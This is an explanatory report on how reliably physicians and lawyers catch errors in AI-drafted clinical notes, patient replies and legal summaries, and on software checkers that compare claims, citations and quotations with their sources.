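In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts, or about 2.7 of the four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five flagged the error involving ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

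Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited other parts of each faulty draft and left the error in.

The simulation only partly tests faithfulness, because physicians could catch the blood clot error by checking the patient's message but needed to know the current guidance to catch the outdated vaccine advice. They also hadn't seen the patient, so a clinician checking a note right after a visit might do better. The results can't show how many of the physicians would have made the same mistakes when writing unaided. Still, two of the four errors could have delayed urgent care, and most of the physicians left them in.

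### What clinicians change in live drafts

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with final notes at the University of California, Irvine, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* They sampled 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians, written with two unnamed commercial AI scribes between September 2024 and August 2025, and found 713 edited passages. Of these, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses, with some passages counted in more than one group. Only 7.2% involved tone or the degree of certainty.

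Some edits corrected obvious mistakes. One draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Other edits made an accurate statement more specific, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". The counts therefore show where clinicians spend their effort, but they are not error rates.

The same group interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians, most of them frequent users of the scribe Abridge, in January and February 2026 (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). The clinicians described errors that only someone who had been in the room would be likely to recognise. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Another included a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come in to discuss them while the scribe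 was recording.

Clinicians also complained about false certainty. One said the draft presented as definite a diagnosis they had called possible. Another found that the scribe recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless they said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. At least 17 of the 30 described editing drafts to fix this kind of problem, yet changes in certainty appeared in only 4.1% of the edited passages in the other study. We can't tell from the edits alone whether false certainty is rare but memorable, or whether clinicians miss it because "due to diabetes" and "likely due to diabetes" read almost the same.

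*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* counted the words doctors added to and deleted from AI drafts. Across 248 notes, twenty emergency doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. The median note gained 50 words and lost none. This fits most accuracy studies, which find that scribes leave out more than they invent. But doctors may also find it easier to add something they wanted to record than to spot a false statement, and an emergency note has to include findings that nobody says aloud.

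### Why edit rates are hard to interpret

Physicians in the Davis pilot left about 15% of drafts unedited, and clinicians in the Hawaii pilot left about 21% unedited. In Hawaii, clinicians reported changing less than a quarter of the text in 83.6% of the notes they rated. These figures alone don't establish that the drafts were accurate, because clinicians may also leave text unchanged when they sign without checking.

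Suppose three doctors each receive 100 drafts, ten of which contain a serious error. The first corrects those ten and leaves the rest alone. The second signs all 100 without reading them. The third rewords 60 drafts to suit her style but notices none of the errors. Their edit rates are 10%, 0% and 60%, but only the first doctor's notes are free of serious errors. The simulation suggests that doctors like the third are common enough to matter.

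Edit logs also don't record whether the clinician opened the transcript or played the recording, so a doctor who checks a dose against the audio and finds it correct leaves the same log as one who didn't check.

The time between the visit and the signature also matters, because memory fades. I.M. Matters (2025) reports on a study of academic primary care in one US health system, in which the odds of a clinician closing a note late were 66.5% lower ten days after the scribe's introduction and 66.0% lower after 50 days. If 30% of notes had been late before, about 13% would be late after a fall of that size. After-hours work rose by 32.1% at first but was 41.7% below its starting level by day 50.

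Earlier signing should help clinicians check a draft from memory, but it could also mean they read it less carefully. The result may not apply to most AI scribes. *For the record* reports that, in what appears to be the same study, human scribes also reviewed the notes, so the clinicians had help with checking.

### How much time is there for review?

Two randomised trials and one large multi-site study measured how much documentation time AI scribes save. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competitor called Nabla, or no scribe from November 2024 to January 2025. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) tested Abridge with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit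 Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic centres.

| Study | Design | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Randomised | Nabla: 9.5% less; DAX: no significant change |
| Afshar and Baumann | Randomised | 0.34 hours less per day (about 20 minutes) |
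| Rotenstein and colleagues | Not randomised, with a comparison group | 16.0 minutes less per 8 hours of scheduled visits |

The Wisconsin figure excludes the most extreme 0.5% of observations. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* gives the trial's main result as 0.36 hours. In the Los Angeles trial, physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving in those visits was probably larger than the average. Similarly, clinicians in the multi-site study who used a scribe for at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes. The multi-site study found no significant change in work outside scheduled hours, and neither did the Wisconsin trial once its outliers were excluded.

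Studies without a comparison group can overstate the time that scribes save. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study in which time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among nonusers, so users' time fell by about 12 seconds more. Clinicians also tend to overestimate the benefit. In Hawaii, many reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, according to the record system's logs.

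Time spent on notes normally includes reading and editing the draft, so these savings already account for any review the clinicians did, but they don't measure how thorough it was. Reading the draft alone takes a noticeable part of the time. The emergency department study estimated that its drafts would take 3.1 hours to read, which implies a speed of about 240 words a minute. At that speed, it takes just under two minutes to read a 444-word note, the average length in Anderson and colleagues' test of five scribes.

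Checking the same note against a transcript of about 2,000 words would take another eight minutes. For a clinician who sees 16 patients in eight hours, that would add more than two hours a day. The average saving of 16 minutes is one minute per patient, so one extra minute of checking per visit would cancel it out. A busy clinician therefore can't realistically compare every note in full with its source and has to choose which statements to check.

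Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use some of the time they save to review documentation for accuracy, answer messages or read records. Documentation time fell by 16 minutes, while total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes. If clinicians spent the full 2.6-minute difference on extra checking, that would be about ten seconds for each of 16 patients. They may also have checked drafts during the documentation time, but the study didn't measure how they divided it.

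Simulations suggest that proper editing takes longer. In *For the record*, clinicians in simulated visits needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, nearly as long as the 4.8 minutes per visit that scribe users in the study of live use spent on notes. Unfamiliarity with the tool may explain much of this, but clinicians in a full clinic may also be checking drafts less thoroughly. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, another simulation, found that scribes cut documentation from 36.3% to 11.2% of the visit but did not significantly shorten visits overall.

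The time saved also depends on who wrote the notes before the AI scribe did. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports a pilot of 710 emergency visits in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A human scribe probably corrects some errors before the physician sees the note.

#### Replies to patients

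AI-drafted replies to patients save even less time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. The researchers warned that reviewing and editing might cancel out longer-term gains. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and did not consistently save time.

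A Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians found that AI drafts often created more editing work than they saved, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. The drafts tended to be too long, skip follow-up questions and include irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. However, the researchers measured how closely drafts matched what physicians would write, and left measuring the actual time spent editing to future work (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

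### What the rules require

According to *For the record*, NHS England's guidance treats a risk assessment as a precondition for safely introducing an AI scribe. A risk assessment can identify the errors a product tends to make, but not whether a particular note contains one. Under the UK medicines regulator's July 2026 guidance, a scribe does not count as a medical device partly because a clinician reviews its drafts, which makes it more important that the review works.

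Doctors in Ontario did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Toronto physicians who use AI scribes, write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that physicians "were assured" that approved scribes met provincial requirements, including those for clinical functions. A doctor who believes that a public agency has tested a product may reasonably read its drafts less closely.

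Requiring clinicians to tick a box confirming that they have checked a note would have the same weakness as the certificates some courts require from lawyers, because a clinician who signs a note without reading it may tick the box without reading it too. A prompt to check a particular item, such as drug doses or allergies, would probably be harder to dismiss by reflex. It would also direct the clinician's limited time to the statements most likely to cause harm.

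### Is clinician review a sufficient safeguard?

Defenders of AI scribes often point out that the draft is not the final note. Will Falk made this argument against the Ontario audit, and it has some support. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinician was also present at the visit, which gives them an advantage over a lawyer checking a summary of a trial they did not attend.

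The speech recognition result may not apply to AI scribes, though, because language models tend to remove the odd wording that would alert a reader to a misheard word.

The opposing argument is that people check less carefully when a system is usually right. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts in their simulation may have led physicians to relax before they reached a faulty one. If so, better software could make clinicians review drafts less carefully. Suppose 20% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch 80% of those errors, so that 4% of signed notes are wrong. If a better product has errors in only 5% of drafts but clinicians now catch only a third of them, 3.3% of signed notes are still wrong.

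These catch rates are invented, and the argument depends on how far vigilance falls, which the simulation couldn't measure because it didn't vary the share of faulty drafts. Clinicians who use a scribe every day may also learn where to look for its mistakes. Most of the Irvine clinicians could describe the mistakes their scribe typically made. But that knowledge can go out of date. Afshar and Baumann warn that vendors can update a scribe without notice, so the product in week 15 may not behave like the one in week 2.

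Physicians in the Los Angeles trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. They had evidently caught those errors, so review does remove some. The simulation, however, is strong evidence that a physician can read and edit a draft and still miss something dangerous. Review seems worth keeping as a safeguard, but the evidence does not justify relying on it alone, particularly for omissions.

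### Complaints and claims over signed notes

Documented malpractice claims over signed AI notes are much harder to find than court sanctions over AI-drafted briefs. That is weak evidence that the notes are safe, because an error can go unnoticed for a long time, as with misread contracts. Even if an error harms a patient, the patient and the next doctor may not know that software drafted the note.

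Clinicians edit drafts with possible legal claims in mind. One clinician interviewed by Guo and colleagues writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of saying that a patient does not have it, as legal protection in case the diagnosis changes. Others make sure the note records the diagnoses they considered and ruled out, since a draft that omits this reasoning can make their care seem less careful than it was.

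Deleting recordings could matter a great deal in a dispute. If a patient complains six months later that the note misstates what they said, a recording kept for 30 days will be gone. The signed note is then the main written evidence of the conversation, and a doctor who missed an error in it may have to explain a statement that nobody made. Keeping recordings longer would help whichever side the recording supports, but it would also require storing many more private conversations that nobody needs to hear again.

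## Can software do part of the checking?

Software is good at finding invented cases and altered quotations because it only has to compare text with a database or a document. It can also flag many unsupported claims, but in two recent tests on medical text, roughly half to three-quarters of the flags were false alarms. It is weakest at finding omissions and at deciding whether a real authority applies to the user's case.

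| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up each citation | Invented cases | False accounts of real cases |
| Matching quotations word for word | Invented or altered quotations | False paraphrases; real words taken out of context |
| Linking each sentence to its source | Nothing by itself, but a reader can check faster | Anything the reader doesn't open or misjudges |
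| Testing each claim against the source | Many unsupported and contradicted claims | Omissions; errors in the source |
| Comparing names and relations | Wrong parties, dates and amounts | Errors that use only names from the source |
| Review by a second model | Potentially any error, including omissions | Errors that both models make |

### Looking up citations and matching quotations

A program can look up every citation in a brief, though gaps in its database will cause some false alarms.

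A program can check a quotation by searching the cited document for the quoted words. In *LabourCrew*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) built this check into an experimental system that answers questions about Bangladesh's labour statute. Their program confirms that the cited passage exists and contains the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing, and drops any claim that fails. A similar program for court filings would also have to allow for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes to a quotation.

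Matching a quotation to its source doesn't test whether the source supports the claim. The same system gives each claim a trust score from 0 to 1. Of that score, 0.35 depends on whether the cited passages exist and 0.25 on whether the quotations match. A claim that accurately quotes a real passage therefore scores at least 0.6, even if the passage doesn't support it. The system uses a language model to look for contradictions and missing exceptions.

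### Do source links make people check more?

Many products link each sentence of an answer or summary to a source passage and leave the reader to judge whether the passage supports it. These links can't show what the answer or summary left out. If the system added a link after writing the sentence, the passage may have little in common with the sentence beyond similar wording.

Clinicians seem to like such links. In usability tests for *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, they found it intuitive to click a sentence and see its source. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot in which physicians who relied on linked summaries of heart failure records often reviewed the chart faster, with no loss of accuracy. But noticing errors in a summary is harder than working accurately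 from a good one.

Most people don't open the links a chatbot cites. In a study by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 303 members of the public asked a chatbot their own questions in March 2024. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, and trusted answers with relevant citations most. They checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and hovering over a link seems to have counted as checking.

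Participants who checked citations reported less trust in the answers. Checking may have lowered their trust, or doubtful people may have been more likely to check. The participants also had little at stake, unlike a lawyer about to sign a brief.

People asked to judge an answer's accuracy don't necessarily check its references. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references on every chatbot, yet their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants who saw references spent more time on their first answer and clicked more, but the study found no evidence that they noticed invalid references.

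The way software presents evidence may help people check claims. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people deciding whether a claim was true engaged more with evidence shown within the answer, for example in a dropdown.

#### Physicians who did look at the sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested what happens when professionals do consider the sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

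When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought no source supported the AI's answer gave up their own in only 2 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it gave up theirs in 15 of 23.

These numbers are small, and wrong answers that appear to have support may simply be more persuasive. The study can't isolate the effect of the citations because no group saw the AI's answers without sources. It shows that looking at a source is not enough if the reader misjudges what it supports, as a lawyer might after finding the overruled rule in *People v. Lopez*. The evidence that links increase trust is stronger than the evidence that they help people catch errors.

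### Testing each claim against the record

VeriFact, a Stanford system that Chung and colleagues built, checks AI-written hospital summaries against the patient's record. It splits both the summary and the record into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 relevant statements from the record. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then uses these to label the summary's statement as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

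VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' consensus for 88.8% of single-fact claims and 92.7% of sentences in AI-written summaries for 100 patients. Clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

The comparison favours the software. The consensus came mainly from a majority vote, which removes individual errors, so a single clinician would probably also agree with the consensus more often than with a colleague. Because most claims in the AI-written summaries were supported, high agreement mainly shows that VeriFact recognises supported claims, and is weaker evidence that it catches the unsupported ones a reader needs it to find.

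VeriFact depends heavily on its search. Agreement on single-fact claims fell from 88.8% to 70.9% when it retrieved five statements instead of 50, with all other settings the same. The order of the statements can matter too. In one example, VeriFact checked a claim that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. A nurse had recorded the mix-up, but doctors had attributed the confusion to an infection. VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported" when it listed the retrieved statements by relevance, and "supported" when it listed them by date. The second label looks wrong, since the nurse didn't write that the mix-up caused the confusion.

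VeriFact does not check for omissions, and it treats everything in the record as true, even an outdated medication list. It can also flag true statements that a clinician adds from a bedside conversation, because they aren't in the record. Agreement on single-fact claims was at most 79.2% for summaries written by clinicians who had access to such information, even with the two negative labels combined.

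### Comparing names and relations

*HalluGraph* (Noël, Sedou and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for legal text. It extracts the people, organisations, dates and legal provisions from both the source and the answer, along with the relations between them, such as "Tenant pays Landlord". It then calculates the share of the answer's items, and the share of its relations, that appear in the source or the question. The final score typically gives items a weight of about 0.7 and relations about 0.3.

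The test used 550 question-and-answer pairs from 25 commercial leases and 550 from 25 appeal court opinions. The researchers made false versions of the answers by swapping names, such as "Parkview Realty Inc." for "Westfield Properties LLC", or adding contradictions. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the checker scores a randomly chosen faithful answer above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1.

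| Checker | Leases | Court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| HalluGraph | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| A model that tests whether one text follows from another | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| A measure of similar meaning (BERTScore) | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The measure of similarity in meaning did little better than guessing, since changing one name barely alters what a passage is about. HalluGraph did much better on court opinions, but on leases it was only slightly better than the second method. On a set of leases with more complicated clauses, its AUC fell to about 0.85 because it sometimes failed to extract names.

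These results probably overstate how well HalluGraph would work in practice. A program that looks for names missing from the source is well suited to catching planted names, but many real errors use only names that are in the source. If a summary reverses "Tenant shall pay Landlord", both names still match and only the relation is wrong, so the score could be about 0.7. A faithful sentence would get the same score if the program failed to match its relation. Relations alone gave an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.87 for names.

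HalluGraph also needs fairly long texts. On a general test, it did worse than guessing because the texts, which averaged 85 words, contained too few names to compare.

### Review by a second model

A second language model can look for any error that its instructions describe, including a misread court decision. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a panel of models can reliably reproduce experts' judgements when checking facts in clinical summaries.

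Its verdicts depend heavily on those instructions, as Fox and colleagues found with scribe notes. A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), automatic checking missed most of the factual errors clinicians had found in long medical answers, even with the best available search and checking models. That system had to find evidence for general medical claims, which is probably harder than checking a summary against one document.

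### What false alarms do to a busy reader

Suppose an AI system's summaries of a case file contain 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong, and a checker catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags (27%) are correct. The checker seems accurate, but good claims are so common that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the errors.

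The checker is still useful to a lawyer who would otherwise check everything. At two minutes per claim, checking the 67 flagged claims takes about two and a quarter hours, while checking all 1,000 takes more than 33. The 933 unflagged claims contain only two errors. But a lawyer who would otherwise have skimmed the summaries spends more than two extra hours checking, nearly three-quarters of it on claims that were correct. If that lawyer gets tired of false alarms and dismisses half the flags unread, they correct about nine of the 20 errors.

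The checker's flags become less reliable as the AI system becomes more accurate. If only two of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the same checker would find about two errors and raise 50 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 25 would mark a real error.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini check AI-written summaries of four kinds of clinical document. Between 4.4% and 8.5% of the summary sentences were unsupported. The checker caught 83% to 95% of them and flagged 13.5% to 24.4% of all sentences. These figures imply that 22% to 39% of the flags were correct. A related model, GPT-5, supplied most of the labels, which may have helped the checker. However, the checker also flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences that clinicians identified in 46 documents.

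CARE lets a hospital choose how much risk to accept and then sets the checker's sensitivity using labelled examples. With a target of 15%, the checker missed at least one unsupported sentence in 6% to 13% of the summaries. A hospital could choose a stricter target, but clinicians would have more flags to review.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports somewhat better precision. In the best of four set-ups, 50.6% of the checker's flags marked real hallucinations, and it caught 47 of 59 affected items.

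### Finding omissions

To find omissions, software has to start from the source and decide what the summary should have included.

The prototype in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* helps check summaries of witness testimony. A language model lists the key facts in the transcript with their page and line numbers. The system marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. A lawyer can use the results to choose between two summaries or improve one, and can click on a fact to read the testimony.

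The prototype also checks the summary's citations. In one example, the summary described a "life insurance policy" worth $10 million. The witness had confirmed the amount but not that it was life insurance, so the system marked the citation as insufficient. The warning is useful because a lawyer who searched the transcript for "$10 million" would have found the amount and might have missed the error.

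The researchers set up the prototype with nine public transcripts, averaging about 3,760 lines each. They report no accuracy figures and no test with lawyers, so the study shows only that such a tool is possible. The list of facts is the weak point, because if the model overlooks an important answer when it makes the list, the tool can't report that the summary left that answer out.

CARE found about 90% of the omissions in clinical documents, but for one hospital's discharge records it did so by highlighting 236 of an average 359 sentences. A doctor checking them all would have to read about two-thirds of the record. GPT-5 had labelled 61% of the sentences in these records as important omissions. That seems far too many for summaries a tenth as long as the record, and suggests that the definition of an omission was too broad. For conversations between doctors and patients, the tool highlighted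 a more manageable 15 of 52 sentences.

In 75 trial reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of omissions unaided and 60.3% with the CARE tool, without taking longer. The paper's headline figure of 79.0% apparently also counts omissions that the tool displayed but the clinician did not find. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, so other clinicians might benefit less.

### When a real citation does not license the claim

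Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should judge legal AI by whether its claims have "legal warrant". A claim has warrant if it meets five separate conditions: the cited authority must exist, support the claim, apply in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances, be current, and have the legal status that the answer gives it.

The main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An AI system says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the federal appeal rules. The rule is real, concerns appeal deadlines and sets a 30-day limit. But the next subparagraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asked on day 40 might wrongly give up the appeal.

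Looking up the citation or matching the quotation would not expose this error. Testing the claim against the cited subparagraph might not either, because the subparagraph's wording supports the answer. The checker would also need the exception and the fact that the opponent is a federal agency. Whether other claims are correct depends on the date or on later decisions, as with the overruled abortion standard in *Casey*.

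Taranukhin and Shwartz illustrate the gap with six questions and three answers to each. None of the answers cited an invented source, but the confident default answer lacked warrant on five of the six questions. They wrote the answers themselves to produce such failures, so the exercise doesn't measure how often real products fail this way. They acknowledge this and say their case would be weaker if testing for warrant rarely changed the assessment of real systems.

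They also consider the objection that lawyers disagree too much about the law for anyone to label answers consistently. They reply that the labels should record disagreement, and that an answer should lose credit for presenting a disputed point as settled. Another obstacle is the expert time required, which they estimate at 125 to 250 hours for a test with 250 questions. A language model could reduce this work by proposing the labels, but they want experts to confirm them for high-risk claims because automated judges can make the same errors as the systems under test.

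Many lawyers who faced sanctions made errors that much simpler checks would have caught. A program that compares quotations with their sources would have flagged all three false quotations in *Farris*, where the cited authorities were real, and the 16 invented quotations in *Fletcher*. These checks are cheap and raise few false alarms, so a firm has good reason to run them on every filing, whatever it thinks of the harder methods.

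But courts mostly catch errors that are easy to look up, so mechanical checks would probably find a smaller share of all the errors in AI-assisted filings than of the errors courts catch. They would also miss an invented quotation if someone removed the quotation marks.
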